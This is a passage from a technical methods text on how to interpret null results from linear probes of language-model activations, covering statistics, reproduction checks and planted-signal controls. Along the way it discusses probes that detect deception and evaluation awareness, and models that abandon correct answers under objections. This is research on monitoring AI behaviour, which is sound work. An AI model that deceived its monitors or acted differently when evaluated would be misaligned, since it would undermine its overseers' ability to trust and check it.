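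Probe results also depend on the language model. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negations. They counted any AUROC above 0.5 as success, a low bar. The probes succeeded on none of the topics with Llama 2 7B, on four with Llama 3.1 8B and on all six with Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. Bao and colleagues think the probes failed because the weaker models don't represent truth consistently. But the two-direction model predicts the same failure even in a language model with a clear $t_G$, whenever $t_P$ is longer than $t_G$. Refitting the probe on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements would help to separate these explanations.

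### Fewer examples than dimensions

A probe with the right labels and form can still miss a signal because it has too few examples to learn the direction. Suppose the noise has standard deviation 1 in each of $d$ coordinates and the class means are $\delta$ apart. With $n$ training examples per class, the difference-in-means direction contains the true difference plus random error with a squared length of about $2d/n$. On new examples its AUROC is about

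$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta^2}{\sqrt{2\,(\delta^2 + 2d/n)}}\right).$$

The table uses $d = 1{,}536$, the size of the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model.

| Training examples per class | AUROC, $\delta = 2$ | AUROC, $\delta = 4$ |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.59 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 0.68 | 0.95 |
| 500 | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| 5,000 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Unlimited | 0.92 | 1.00 |

With 20 examples per class, a probe for the weaker signal would usually score below a threshold of 0.65, even though a well-fitted probe would reach 0.92. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so these exact values won't apply to them.

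A probe can work even with fewer training examples than activation dimensions. Levy and Geva trained on 1,800 numbers with 4,096-dimensional activations, and the digits were still readable. Plotting the held-out score against training set size shows whether more data would help. If the curve is still rising at the largest size, the experimenter needs more data before recording a null. The smallest detectable effect depends instead on the number of test examples.

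### Penalties and noisy labels

A very strong L2 penalty turns logistic regression into a difference-in-means probe. For balanced classes, the weights that minimise the penalised loss approach

$$w \approx \frac{\mu^+ - \mu^-}{8\lambda}$$

as $\lambda$ grows. Shrinking all the weights together doesn't change the AUROC, so the signal may survive. But the probe loses its ability to correct for coordinates that vary for other reasons, and one huge coordinate can then hide the signal, as in the example of the coordinate with a standard deviation of 80.

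If the penalty is too weak, the probe fits noise in the training set. If there is no penalty and the classes are perfectly separable, no best set of weights exists. The weights keep growing until the solver stops, so the result depends partly on the iteration limit.

The same setting can be too strong in one experiment and too weak in another. Scikit-learn adds up the losses instead of averaging them, so in the notation used here

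$$\lambda = \frac{1}{2nC},$$

with $n$ now the total number of training examples. At $C = 0.01$, $\lambda$ is 1.25 for 40 examples and 0.005 for 10,000. An experimenter who copies $C$ from a paper with a larger dataset therefore gets a much stronger penalty. It is safer to try values of $C$ from about $10^{-4}$ to $10^{2}$ and choose among them using only the training data.

Random errors in the training labels weaken the signal without changing its direction on average. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels in each class is wrong, the expected difference between the labelled groups is

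$$\big[(1-\varepsilon)\mu^+ + \varepsilon\mu^-\big] - \big[(1-\varepsilon)\mu^- + \varepsilon\mu^+\big] = (1-2\varepsilon)(\mu^+ - \mu^-).$$

If the labels have an error rate of $\varepsilon$, the probe needs about $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many examples to learn the direction as well as it would from correct labels. That is 1.6 times as many at an error rate of 10% and 6.3 times at 30%.

Systematic label errors are worse than random ones because they change the direction the probe learns. Levinstein and Herrmann warn in *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs* that with inaccurate labels, a probe might score better by detecting what people commonly believe than by detecting what is true. A related problem is that the model may not know the facts being labeled. If a small model has never learned where a city is, the correct label for that city is noise with respect to the model's activations.

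### Cross-validated accuracy below 50%

In small datasets, cross-validation can give accuracies well below 50% when there is no signal. For example, suppose 20 true and 20 false sentences are divided at random into five folds of eight. If a test fold contains five true sentences and three false ones, the training set has 15 true and 17 false. A probe that learns only which class is more common in training will label every test sentence "false" and get three of the eight right. Its average accuracy over all possible folds is 38%.

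Holding out one sentence at a time is worse. The held-out sentence always belongs to the class that is rarer in the training set, so the same probe gets every sentence wrong. Pooling the scores from all the folds gives an AUROC of 0 as well.

An experimenter might easily mistake such a score for a reversed signal. Stratified folds, which keep the class proportions the same in every fold, prevent it. Shuffling the labels and rerunning the same folds shows what the pipeline scores without a signal. If that baseline is 38%, an accuracy of 50% may be evidence of a signal, although someone who assumed a baseline of 50% would call it a null. Pairs like those in Yen's data also have to stay in the same fold.

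Collecting more data is another check. In an informal experiment on LLaMA 2 13B, probe accuracies were far below 50%, and the experimenter reran the probes on 10,000 prompts, mainly to make sure that such scores would not appear in a larger dataset. The imbalance between folds shrinks as a dataset grows, so a score far below chance that persists with thousands of examples is more likely to come from split pairs or swapped labels.

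### Did the model encode it, or did the probe compute it?

When a flexible probe finds a property that a linear probe misses, researchers disagree about whether the linear null was false.

On one view, a model encodes a property if any function of its activations gives the right answer. By that standard, the linear probe's null result for the black and white labels was false, because a probe with a hidden layer succeeded. But this view makes true nulls very rare. A powerful enough probe could compute the board from activations that merely preserve the list of moves, because the moves determine the board.

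Li and colleagues had two reasons to think this had not happened in Othello-GPT. First, the same kind of probe did badly on a network with random weights, even though such a network also preserves some information about the moves. Second, they edited the activations until the probe classified one disc as a different colour, and the network's predicted moves changed to fit the new board. In Nanda and colleagues' comparison, such edits reduced the average number of wrong moves, judged against the new board, from 2.72 to 0.12.

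This evidence shows that the probe did not work out the whole board by itself. The probe may still have done the last step, combining ownership with the turn to get colour, and the later result suggests that it did. Control tasks can measure how much a flexible probe can learn on its own.

On the other view, a model encodes a property only if a simple readout can find it. One argument is that the model's own layers start by taking weighted sums of the activations, so they can directly use a linearly readable property. Nanda and colleagues also changed the network's moves by adding a single "mine" or "yours" vector to the activations at each layer, which left 0.10 wrong moves on average. By this standard, the linear probe's null result for colour was true, because the network has a direction for ownership but none for colour. It would be a false null only if someone concluded from it that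 the network does not track the board.

Nanda and colleagues add that what counts as linear depends on which quantity the experimenter names. A neuron that stores squared distance encodes distance non-linearly but squared distance linearly, and squared distance may be the more natural quantity in a formula for gravity. On either view, success with a flexible probe is a reason to look for a label that a linear probe can predict, and to test that label on new data.

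## Reproducing an earlier result on the same model

Checks on single choices, such as decoding the selected token, find only the faults that the experimenter thought to look for. A reproduction check tests the whole pipeline at once. The experimenter uses the pipeline that gave the null result to try to reproduce someone else's published result on the same model, then compares the numbers. If they don't match, it is too early to report the null result.

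### Why it has to be the same model

When a reproduction fails on a different model, either the pipeline has a fault or the two models differ. Models differ so often that such a failure is weak evidence of a pipeline fault.

*Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) retested three methods for changing a model's output through its internal activations. The original studies had tried each method on only a few models. One of the methods, DoLa, aims to make answers more factual. It compares the model's final prediction for the next token with the prediction an earlier layer would give, and favours tokens whose probability rose in between. The table gives results on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The score is the share of probability the model puts on the correct answers.

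| Model | Without DoLa | With DoLa |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| Qwen 2 72B | 0.63 | 0.46 |

The original DoLa paper reported results only for the first Llama family. Someone who tested a correct implementation on Llama 3 8B would find no gain and look for a bug that isn't there.

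Settings don't carry over reliably between models either. A function vector is a sum of average outputs from selected attention heads, computed from prompts that demonstrate a task, such as naming a country's capital. Adding it to a prompt without demonstrations should make the model do the task. In the original study on GPT-J, about ten heads were enough. In Mistral 7B v0.3, Da Silva and colleagues saw no effect on the capitals task with fewer than 128 of the 1,024 heads, and the effect kept growing up to 512 heads. Across all their models and tasks, function vectors with the original settings reached 90% of five-demonstration accuracy in only 20% of cases. Searching over the settings raised this to 52%.

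These methods intervene on a model instead of probing it. There is some evidence that the directions probes read also vary between models, though perhaps less. In *How well do truth probes generalise?*, a researcher who posts as mishajw tested truth probes on the chat version of Llama 2 13B, and mentions in the discussion that some of the same experiments gave very different results on the 7B version. Differences between models also make the reversed deception scores, between 0.157 and 0.273, hard to interpret. Apollo Research built its probes on Llama 3.3 70B, and the later researcher tested five smaller models with a different pipeline, so either change could have caused the reversal.

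### The procedure

1. Choose a published result on the same model that is close to the new question in property, position and effect size. For a null about truth at the full stop, a good target is an earlier truth result at the full stop. A sentiment result averaged over the whole text would test much less of the pipeline.

2. Fix the checkpoint and its revision. The base and chat versions of a model have different weights, and so does a quantised copy. The files in an online model repository can also change after publication, including the tokeniser and the chat template. Passing a commit hash as `revision` to `from_pretrained`, for both the model and the tokeniser, prevents this. Noël pinned every model in this way. The versions of the software libraries belong in the record too: Da Silva and colleagues left Gemma 2 and OLMo 2 out of one experiment because caching and tokenisation had changed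 between versions of Hugging Face's library.

3. Write down how close the numbers have to be, and what will happen if they aren't.

4. If the original researchers released scores for each layer or item, recompute their headline number from those files. This needs no model. It shows whether both sides mean the same thing by the score, and it is how a swapped layer and item axis comes to light, as in the two files that Noël examined.

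5. Score the released direction on new activations. Nothing is fitted here, so a match clears the prompt, the tokens, the position, the pooling and the layer in one go. It doesn't test centring, which leaves the AUROC of a fixed direction unchanged.

6. Refit the direction from the original training texts. A match here also clears the training labels, the centring and the penalty.

7. Compare the scores layer by layer, and not only at the best layer.

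The results of steps 5 and 6 together narrow down where a fault is.

| Released direction | Refitted direction | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Matches | Matches | No fault found |
| Matches | Too low | Training texts, labels, centring or penalty |
| Too low | Matches | Layer number, hook point, or a rescaling that belongs with the released direction |
| Too low | Too low | Prompt, tokens, position or pooling, or the original result |

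The check uses the released direction because refitting can hide a layer error (third row) that a fixed direction exposes.

Step 7 finds layer errors that the best score hides. In Leung's negation task, code that reads one layer too late still gets a best score of 1.000, but at layer 4 it gets 0.88 instead of 0.73. To look for such a shift, the experimenter can take the published scores $a_\ell$ and the new scores $b_\ell$ and compute

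$$\frac{1}{N_k}\sum_\ell \big(a_\ell - b_{\ell+k}\big)^2$$

for $k = -1, 0, 1$, where $N_k$ is the number of layers that overlap. If the smallest value is not at $k = 0$, the two sides probably number their layers differently. This works only where the scores change from layer to layer. If the original researchers released directions for every layer, the cosines between released and refitted directions give a sharper test.

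Effect size matters in step 1 because a strong signal can remain detectable despite a serious fault. If the noise is Gaussian and a fault halves the signal-to-noise ratio, an AUROC of $A$ becomes $\Phi\big(\tfrac{1}{2}\Phi^{-1}(A)\big)$.

| Published AUROC | With half the signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.94 |
| 0.99 | 0.88 |
| 0.90 | 0.74 |
| 0.70 | 0.60 |

An experimenter who sees 0.94 on an easy target may decide that the pipeline works, even if a fault has lowered that score. The same fault would push a signal of 0.70 below a threshold of 0.65. The experimenter therefore has to compare the score with the published number, because a faulty pipeline can still score well above chance.

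### How close is close enough

The right tolerance depends mostly on whether both sides score the same items. With the same items, the same weights and the same direction, only rounding should separate the two results. With a new sample of items, sampling error enters twice, and the difference between the two AUROCs has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{s_1^2 + s_2^2},$$

where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the standard errors of the two scores. With 200 items per class and an AUROC near 0.75, each is about 0.024, so the difference will often be as large as 0.05 and will exceed 0.067 about one time in twenty. A comparison on the original items can detect much smaller faults, so it is worth getting those items even if the new experiment will use others.

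Before starting their main study of models that give up correct answers, Aamir and Bin Adil required their new code to reproduce two rates from their previous study, on its original questions, to within the confidence intervals they had published. The model switched to a wrong answer at a rate of 0.422, inside the interval from 0.362 to 0.473. It abandoned its answer at a rate of 0.009, inside the interval from 0.006 to 0.024.

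This check was sensible but loose, because a shift of about 0.05 in either direction would still have fallen within the first interval. A confidence interval describes how much the rate might vary with other questions, but both runs used the same questions. Counting how many individual answers got the same label in both runs would have been stricter. Neither rate depends on saved activations, so the check also could not have caught a fault in the probing code.

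The second condition did involve activations. It required a cosine of at least 0.97 between the CPU and GPU directions, and the measured cosine was 1. But both runs used the same code, so if that code had read the wrong token, it would have done so on both processors, and the cosine would still have been 1.

The probes' AUROC rose between the two studies, from 0.582 to 0.632 for Qwen2.5 1.5B and from 0.548 to 0.569 for Llama 3.2 1B. The new study used more questions and several wordings of each objection, so there is no particular reason to suspect a fault. Still, refitting the old probes on the old questions would have taken little effort and tested the probing code directly.

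Aamir and Bin Adil had also planned to start only if their two text-generation engines agreed. When that check failed, they dropped the condition and instead ruled out any causal comparison between engines. They disclosed the change, and the new rule was stricter for the comparisons that mattered. Some changes of this kind will be less benign, so step 3 includes the consequences of a miss as well as the tolerance.

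It helps to run one's own pipeline twice before setting a tight tolerance. Aamir and Bin Adil found that their significance thresholds moved by up to 0.02 between runs with the same random seed. Their code looped over a Python set of questions, and the order of a set can change each time the program starts. Until they fixed this by sorting the questions, a tolerance below 0.02 would not have made sense for those thresholds.

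### Three unstated conventions

Noël could attempt a reproduction because the directions and contrast set from a 2026 study of evaluation awareness were public. He scored the released directions for four Qwen2.5 models on his own activations. He had to work out three conventions that the study's description left open: which tokens to leave out of the average (the beginning-of-sequence token and whitespace-only tokens), which line endings the prompt file uses, and whether to truncate long prompts (they are not truncated). After that, his values for three of the four models were within 0.002 of the published ones.

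The fourth was Qwen2.5 7B. Its published score, measured as the distance of the best layer's AUROC from 0.5, was 0.190. The released direction scored about 0.210 on Noël's activations, and two directions rebuilt from scratch scored 0.241 and 0.260. He attributes the disagreement to the nearly flat top of this model's layer curve.

Another problem with this model as a target is that meaningless directions score above the published 0.190 on average. Noël produced such directions by randomly swapping the two classes within the training pairs. The same procedure then averaged 0.220 with one version of the prompt and 0.203 with the other. Across the four models and two prompt versions, these directions scored between 70% and 116% of the published values.

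Whether this matters depends on what the experimenter wants to learn. If two programs score the same released direction on the same texts and their results agree to three decimals, they almost certainly do the same computation, even if the direction is random. But to show that a pipeline can find a signal by fitting its own probe, the experimenter needs to reproduce a score clearly above what a random direction gets. Otherwise the new probe can match the earlier score without finding any signal.

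Noël wrote 12 versions of the pipeline from the published description, and differences between them accounted for 27.5% of the variance in his scores, more than any other single source. The generalizability coefficient for comparing models was 0.526 with one fixed version and 0.041 when the version could also vary. In a separate run of nine versions, some of which were also among the 12, the coefficient ranged from 0.048 to 0.477 depending on which version he fixed.

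Two careful people working from the same description can therefore get quite different numbers. If someone has only the text of a paper to work from, a mismatch is weak evidence that either side made a mistake.

### Repeating oneself and reproducing others

The 2026 pooling test on Llama 3.2 3B began with an attempt to reproduce a score from the researcher's previous study. The new score had to fall within 0.020 of the old one, a tolerance set in advance. The old score was 0.2207 and the new one was 0.2204.

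A match like this shows that nothing important has changed since the last run. The comparison would reveal an updated library, a different tokeniser or a damaged file, but not an error that both runs share, such as the wrongly opened assistant messages in the role-play data, which were already in the previous study.

Comparing with someone else's score might not have caught the problem either, because the score after the correction was 0.218, well within the tolerance. Comparing the finished prompts would have shown the problem at once, which is a reason to compare prompts and token ids even when the scores agree.

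The previous study also had a control that required an AUROC of 0.94, and it scored 0.9365. The researcher recorded this as a miss and did not present the later match of 0.2204 with 0.2207 as a replication of Apollo Research's work. This was right, because the pipeline was known to differ from Apollo's. For instance, it averaged over reasoning that Apollo's released settings leave out. But the 0.0035 shortfall means little, because sampling error alone is about 0.012 for an AUROC of 0.94 with 200 examples per class. Even a pipeline with no faults would often miss a hard cut-off at 0.94.

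Running another group's released code tests the experimenter's environment and data, but the experimenter inherits any bugs in that code. Writing the pipeline independently and then matching the published number takes more work but is a more thorough test.

### A replication of truth probes from three papers

In a broader study, *How well do truth probes generalise?*, mishajw implemented eight methods for fitting a linear probe and collected 18 datasets from three papers: *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, *Representation Engineering* and *The Geometry of Truth*. mishajw fitted every method on every dataset at ten layers, producing about 1,500 probes, and then tested each probe on all 18 datasets.

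The main measure is recovered accuracy. For a probe with accuracy $a$ on some dataset, it is

$$R = \min\!\left(1, \frac{a}{a^*}\right),$$

where $a^*$ is the accuracy of the best probe that mishajw trained on that dataset itself. The best probe overall was a difference-in-means direction at layer 21, trained on a dataset that asks which category a text belongs to. Its recovered accuracy averaged 92.8%. From layer 13 onward, 36% of all probes recovered more than 80%.

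These percentages compare mishajw's probes with each other, not with the results in the original papers, so a fault that lowers every accuracy can leave them unchanged. They also make weak probes look better on hard datasets. If the best probe on a two-choice dataset is only 62.5% accurate, random guessing recovers 80% of its accuracy. On one dataset of paired city statements, the best probe was 99.3% accurate, so guessing recovers about 50%.

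The comparison with published numbers is in a separate validation, which set three targets:

| Data | Target |
|---|---|
| ARC Easy, a set of school science questions | 80% accuracy, because this was one of the easiest datasets |
| Datasets from *The Geometry of Truth* | Close to 100%, because the paper reports more than 97% on each |
| Datasets from *Representation Engineering* | At least the published accuracy, because the original probes had very few training examples |

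These checks are useful but not strict. The ARC Easy target is an expectation, not a published result for that probe. The *Geometry of Truth* datasets are so easy that a pipeline could lose part of the signal and still come close to 97%. The third target has no upper limit, so a score inflated by training examples leaking into the test set would still pass. *Discovering Latent Knowledge* came out in 2022, before Llama 2, so its accuracies can't be same-model targets.

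The most convincing agreement was on the poor score of linear discriminant analysis, one of the eight methods, which corrects the difference-in-means direction for the covariance of the activations. It generalised much worse than the others, and mishajw suspected a bug. A bug was less likely because the code just called the standard scikit-learn function, and the method did well on data like its training data, failing only on other datasets. A co-author of *The Geometry of Truth* then replied that they had found the same thing. A bug could easily lower a score, but it would be unlikely to reproduce another group's pattern of good scores on familiar data and bad scores elsewhere.

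### Searching for the fault

If the original code still runs, the quickest method is to pass one item through the original and new pipelines and compare the intermediate results in order: the prompt as bytes, the token ids, the activation at the chosen layer, and the score. The fault is in the step that produced the first result that differs. One item is often enough, but comparing the shortest and longest items will also catch padding and truncation errors.

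With only a written description, the experimenter has to test the choices it leaves open. It is best to start from one fixed version, change one choice at a time, change it back, and record every score. Four yes-or-no choices take five runs this way, or 16 if the experimenter tries every combination. When the runs take little compute, all 16 are worth doing, because two faults can cancel each other out. For example, if the tokeniser adds a second beginning-of-sequence token and the index is also one too high, the code reads the right token, and correcting either fault alone makes the score worse.

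A search like this can also find a match by luck. Suppose 12 versions give scores spread evenly over a range of 0.1, and the experimenter accepts anything within 0.002 of the published value. Each version has about a 4% chance of matching, so the chance that at least one does is

$$1 - 0.96^{12} \approx 39\%.$$

With a tolerance of 0.02, a chance match is practically certain. If a single version has to match on at least three of four models, the chance falls to about 0.3%, assuming the scores vary independently between models. Noël's agreement on three models is therefore much better evidence that he found the right conventions than a match on one model. Someone with a single model can run a similar check by choosing the version on one published dataset and confirming it on another.

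The search should include only choices consistent with the paper's description. If the pipeline matches the earlier result only when it does something the paper rules out, the paper may contain an error.

### When to suspect the original

Da Silva and colleagues found such an error when they reran DoLa on the model used in the original paper. DoLa scores each candidate token by the logarithm of the ratio of its final-layer probability to its earlier-layer probability. To evaluate an answer, one must convert these scores into probabilities with a softmax and then sum the log probabilities of the answer's tokens. The original evaluation skipped the softmax and summed the raw scores.

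Raw scores can be positive, so an answer can win just by being longer. If every token scores 0.5, a four-token answer gets 2 and a ten-token answer gets 5. With negative scores, longer answers lose instead. The table shows the correction's effect on Llama 7B.

| Measure on TruthfulQA | Without DoLa | DoLa as published | DoLa with the softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the top answer | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
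| Probability on correct answers | 0.41 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| Correct answers ranked above wrong ones | 0.19 | 0.32 | 0.28 |

The published improvement in the second row was 0.23, and the corrected one is 0.11. DoLa still works on this model, but an experimenter with correct code would have found less than half the published improvement. The first row matches exactly. When some measures from the same run agree and others don't, the activations are probably fine, and the fault is more likely in how either the original experiment or the reproduction computes the measures that disagree.

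Other signs also suggest that the error is in the original result. The experimenter's pipeline may reproduce several other results on the same model but not this one. The published value may lie outside the range that all reasonable versions of the pipeline produce. Or the released files may contradict the paper, as when a score file has a different number of layers from the model it names. Even then, it is better to ask the original researchers before claiming an error. Noël wrote to both groups whose files he had examined, and took no position on which orientation of the axes they had intended.

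A result may also fail to reproduce even though neither experiment contains a mistake. In their previous study, Aamir and Bin Adil found that Llama 3.2 1B was much more likely to give in to an emotional objection than to a simple one, with an odds ratio of 4.0. That study used one sentence for each kind of objection, and with five wordings of each, the odds ratio was 0.86 and not significant. The first result described those particular sentences. It could still be used to check code with the same sentences, but it would be a poor reason to expect the effect elsewhere.

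### When there seems to be no result on the same model

Sometimes the only known positive result comes from a model whose weights are not public. In 2025, Lindsey at Anthropic tested whether Claude models could notice changes to their own activations. He added a vector for a concept to the activations partway through the model, told the model he might do this, and asked whether it detected an injected thought. A trial counted as a success only if the model said yes, named the concept, remained coherent, and reported the injection immediately. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials.

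Another researcher later tried the same test on Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest models with public weights. None of 400 trials met the criteria, and 80 trials without an injection produced no false alarms. The main runs used two concepts and layer 84 of 126, with further runs at layers 70, 90 and 100. The researcher tentatively concluded that the ability comes from Anthropic's particular training and is not a general property of large chat models.

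This experiment reads the model's answers instead of using a probe, but the same reasoning applies to its null result. The new experiment used a different model and different injection code from the original. It also used a different numerical precision, because the researcher had the resources to run only an 8-bit version. Any of these differences could explain the null result, as the researcher acknowledged. Nobody outside Anthropic could have tested the code on Claude first.

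However, there was an earlier result on the same model. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, ran the injection test on Llama 3.1 405B and on Qwen3 235B with 821 concepts. The table gives the lowest and highest rates across the layers they tried, with the layer in brackets.

| Model | Reports an injection | Names the right concept | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
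| Llama 3.1 405B | 4.3% (L70) to 31.7% (L30) | 0.7% (L80) to 12.9% (L30) | 0 of 50 |
| Qwen3 235B | 3.6% (L80) to 53.9% (L30) | 1.3% (L80) to 13.9% (L70) | 0 of 30 |

The layers tested in the null experiment were all far from the best one. L30 is much earlier than layer 70, whether 30 is a block number or a percentage of the model's depth, which would put it at about block 38. If the true success rate was 0.7%, as at the weakest layer, 400 independent trials would have a 6% chance of producing no successes. The real chance is higher, because many strongly steered responses are incoherent and the null experiment used stricter criteria. At a success rate of 12.9%, 400 trials should produce about 52 successes.

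The choice of layer therefore plausibly explains the null result, but the comparison doesn't prove it. The percentages leave out incoherent responses, and the grading instructions were very lenient about what counted as naming the concept. The two experiments also used different concepts, and their injection strengths may not be on the same scale.

A test that uses only the model's final answer may also miss effects of an injection that appear in earlier layers. Lederman and Mahowald took trials in which the model denied any injection and applied its output matrix to activations from the middle layers. The ratio of the probability of "yes" to that of "no" was often 10 to 1,000 times as high as without an injection, but it fell again in the late layers. On ordinary questions whose correct answer was "no", injections lowered this ratio.

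Researchers still disagree about whether any of this is introspection. At many layers, the injected models were just as likely to claim that a different model had received an injection, though they had no evidence about that model. In 29% of trials at L30 and the highest strength, Qwen3 also claimed to feel that it had hands. Lederman and Mahowald believe that a real effect remains at some layers, but that it lets the model detect only that something is unusual. The 31.7% result at L30 can still serve as a reproduction check, because a working pipeline should produce that number whether or not it reflects introspection.

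A researcher can therefore test the 405B null in stages. They would first run Lederman and Mahowald's setup at L30 and see whether the rates match, then change one thing at a time towards the setup that gave the null, in this order: the 8-bit weights, the two concepts, the layer, and the stricter criteria. The step at which the successes disappear would show what caused the null.

If a search finds no earlier result on the same model, there are two partial substitutes. One is to reproduce the positive result on its original model and then change only the model. This tests the code, but the layer and other settings may not carry over, as with function vectors, so the experimenter has to search for them again on the new model. The other is to reproduce a different property on the new model, at the same position and with a similar effect size. This tests how the pipeline reads that model, but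 not the texts and labels for the property being studied. They catch different faults, so it is worth doing both where the weights are available. For a closed model such as Claude, only the second is possible, together with a positive control, which is a test of the pipeline on a signal known to be there.

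## Measuring what the pipeline could have detected

A pipeline that reproduces a published AUROC of 0.99 can find a signal of that strength but may still miss a weaker one. To interpret a null result, the experimenter needs to know how reliably the pipeline detects signals as weak as the one they were looking for.

### Three kinds of positive control

The easiest positive control is to probe for an obvious contrast, such as English versus French sentences. A pipeline that fails this test is broken, but passing it rules out only gross faults, such as scrambled labels or activations that are the same for every prompt.

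A known signal of similar strength is a harder test. If the experimenter is looking for an AUROC of around 0.70, the control should be a property that earlier work found at about 0.70 on the same model, at the same position and with as many examples. Such results can be hard to find, so one substitute is to take a strong signal and flip the labels on a random share of the examples. By the formula for label errors, flipping 30% of the test labels lowers an AUROC of 0.99 to about 0.70. Flipping the training labels as well makes the direction harder to learn, though label errors don't imitate every way a signal can be weak.

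The third kind is a planted signal. The experimenter adds an artificial difference of a chosen size between the activations of two classes, then counts how often the pipeline finds it. Only this kind shows how the pipeline's sensitivity varies with the strength of the signal.

### What the test set alone can reveal

Before running any control, the experimenter can calculate the smallest AUROC that the test set could detect. With 100 examples per class, the standard error of the AUROC for a probe at chance, $\sqrt{(n_1+n_2+1)/(12\,n_1 n_2)}$, is 0.041. A two-sided test at the 5% level therefore has an upper threshold of $0.5 + 1.96 \times 0.041 = 0.58$. A probe whose true AUROC is 0.58 exceeds this threshold only half the time. To exceed it 80% of the time, its true AUROC must be another 0.84 standard errors higher, near 0.61.

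| Test examples per class | Standard error at chance | Upper threshold | Detected 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.092 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| 50 | 0.058 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| 100 | 0.041 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| 500 | 0.018 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| 2,000 | 0.009 | 0.52 | 0.53 |

The size of the smaller class limits how precise the estimate can be. With 20 deceptive responses and 2,000 honest ones, the standard error is 0.065 and the value in the last column would be 0.68. The formula also assumes independent examples, so ten paraphrases of one question provide less information than ten different questions.

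These figures describe the fitted probe's score, which can be far below that of the best possible direction. The table does not account for training, so it gives a best case.

### Planting a signal in stored activations

A planted signal tests the fit and the test set together. Let $x_i$ be the stored activations from the null experiment, $z_i = \pm 1$ a random label, $v$ a direction of length 1 and $s$ the standard deviation of the activations along $v$. The experimenter replaces each activation with

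$$x_i' = x_i + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\varepsilon\, s\, z_i\, v .$$

The two classes are then $\varepsilon$ standard deviations apart along $v$. If the noise is Gaussian, scoring with $v$ itself gives an AUROC of $\Phi(\varepsilon/\sqrt2)$, so $\varepsilon = 0.74$ corresponds to 0.70 and $\varepsilon = 1.81$ to 0.90.

```python
def plant(X, eps, rng):                 # X has an even number of rows
    z = rng.permutation(np.repeat([1, -1], len(X) // 2))
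    v = rng.standard_normal(X.shape[1])
    v /= np.linalg.norm(v)
    return X + 0.5 * eps * (X @ v).std() * np.outer(z, v), z
```

1. Draw new random labels and a new direction for each run. The random labels keep any real signal out of the measurement. If the real labels come in pairs or groups, the random ones need the same structure.
2. Run everything that follows on the altered activations exactly as in the real experiment, including centring, the choice of layer and penalty, the fit and the threshold.
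3. Record whether the score passes. Repeat about 200 times for each of six or more values of $\varepsilon$, starting at zero.
4. Plot the share of runs that pass against $\varepsilon$. The value at $\varepsilon = 0$ is the false alarm rate.

The next table shows the approximate curve for a difference-in-means probe with 1,536 coordinates and 100 training and 100 test examples per class, assuming equal noise in every direction.

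| $\varepsilon$ | AUROC along the planted direction | Typical AUROC of the fitted probe | Runs that detect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 5% |
| 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.53 | 10% |
| 1.0 | 0.76 | 0.55 | 23% |
| 1.5 | 0.86 | 0.61 | 76% |
| 2.0 | 0.92 | 0.68 | over 99% |

The test set can detect a score of 0.61, but with so few training examples, the fitted probe reaches that score only when the signal is strong enough for an ideal probe to score about 0.86. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so the true relationship between signal strength and the fitted probe's score has to be measured by experiment.

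The choice of $v$ matters for the same reason. A probe that corrects for covariance can find a random direction more easily than a direction along which the activations already vary a lot. The difference-in-means direction of some other property, fitted on other texts, is a more realistic choice, and it makes sense to plot results for both. If the pipeline averages over tokens, the experimenter should plant the signal at a few tokens before the averaging to measure the dilution directly. If the pipeline searches over layers, the signal should go in only a few neighbouring layers.

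Planting a signal in saved activations can't detect faults that occurred before the activations were saved. If the code saved activations from the token "in" instead of "France", the planted signal is added to the wrong activations, and the pipeline still finds it. Reproducing an earlier result tests those steps.

Braun measured sensitivity in this way for a protocol that uses probes to test whether a benchmark's questions were in a model's training data. He defines a detection floor, the smallest exposure at which the test succeeds 80% of the time, and wants it next to every null. In two simulations with artificial activations, the protocol found a planted effect of strength 1.5 in 86% and 78% of runs, and one of strength 3 every time. Below about 1 it was unreliable. (His scale differs from $\varepsilon$ here.)

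On real models, Braun found a source of noise that the simulations did not include. The protocol subtracts a baseline to correct for ordinary differences between the two sets of texts, and re-estimating that baseline changed the result more than shuffling the labels did. Once he allowed for this, his only significant p-value rose from 0.0075 to 0.0745. The original test's sensitivity on artificial data was therefore a poor predictor of its sensitivity on real data, which is a reason to plant signals in the real activations.

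His simulations also show why a correct false alarm rate is not evidence of sensitivity. The baseline depends on a text feature the analyst picks. With a worse feature, detection fell from 82.5% to 45%, while false alarms stayed at or below 5%.

### A control that every model passed

In November 2026, Aamir and Bin Adil used a positive control to argue that their null results were real. They asked eight models 568 trivia questions and raised four kinds of objection: plain doubt, an appeal to authority, distress, and an appeal to other people's opinions. For questions on which a model sometimes switched to a wrong answer and sometimes didn't, they averaged the difference between the activations in the two cases at the last token of the prompt. They held out one question at a time for testing.

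A direction passed if its AUROC was at least 0.70 and more than two standard deviations above the mean AUROC of 20 runs with shuffled labels. Both conditions were fixed in advance.

| Model | Questions with both outcomes | AUROC | Shuffled-label threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 17 | 0.678 | 0.686 | fail |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 61 | 0.632 | 0.580 | fail |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 66 | 0.617 | 0.572 | fail |
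| Qwen2.5 7B | 75 | 0.778 | 0.574 | pass |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 61 | 0.720 | 0.618 | pass |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 84 | 0.569 | 0.559 | fail |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 84 | 0.655 | 0.603 | fail |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84 | 0.710 | 0.602 | pass |

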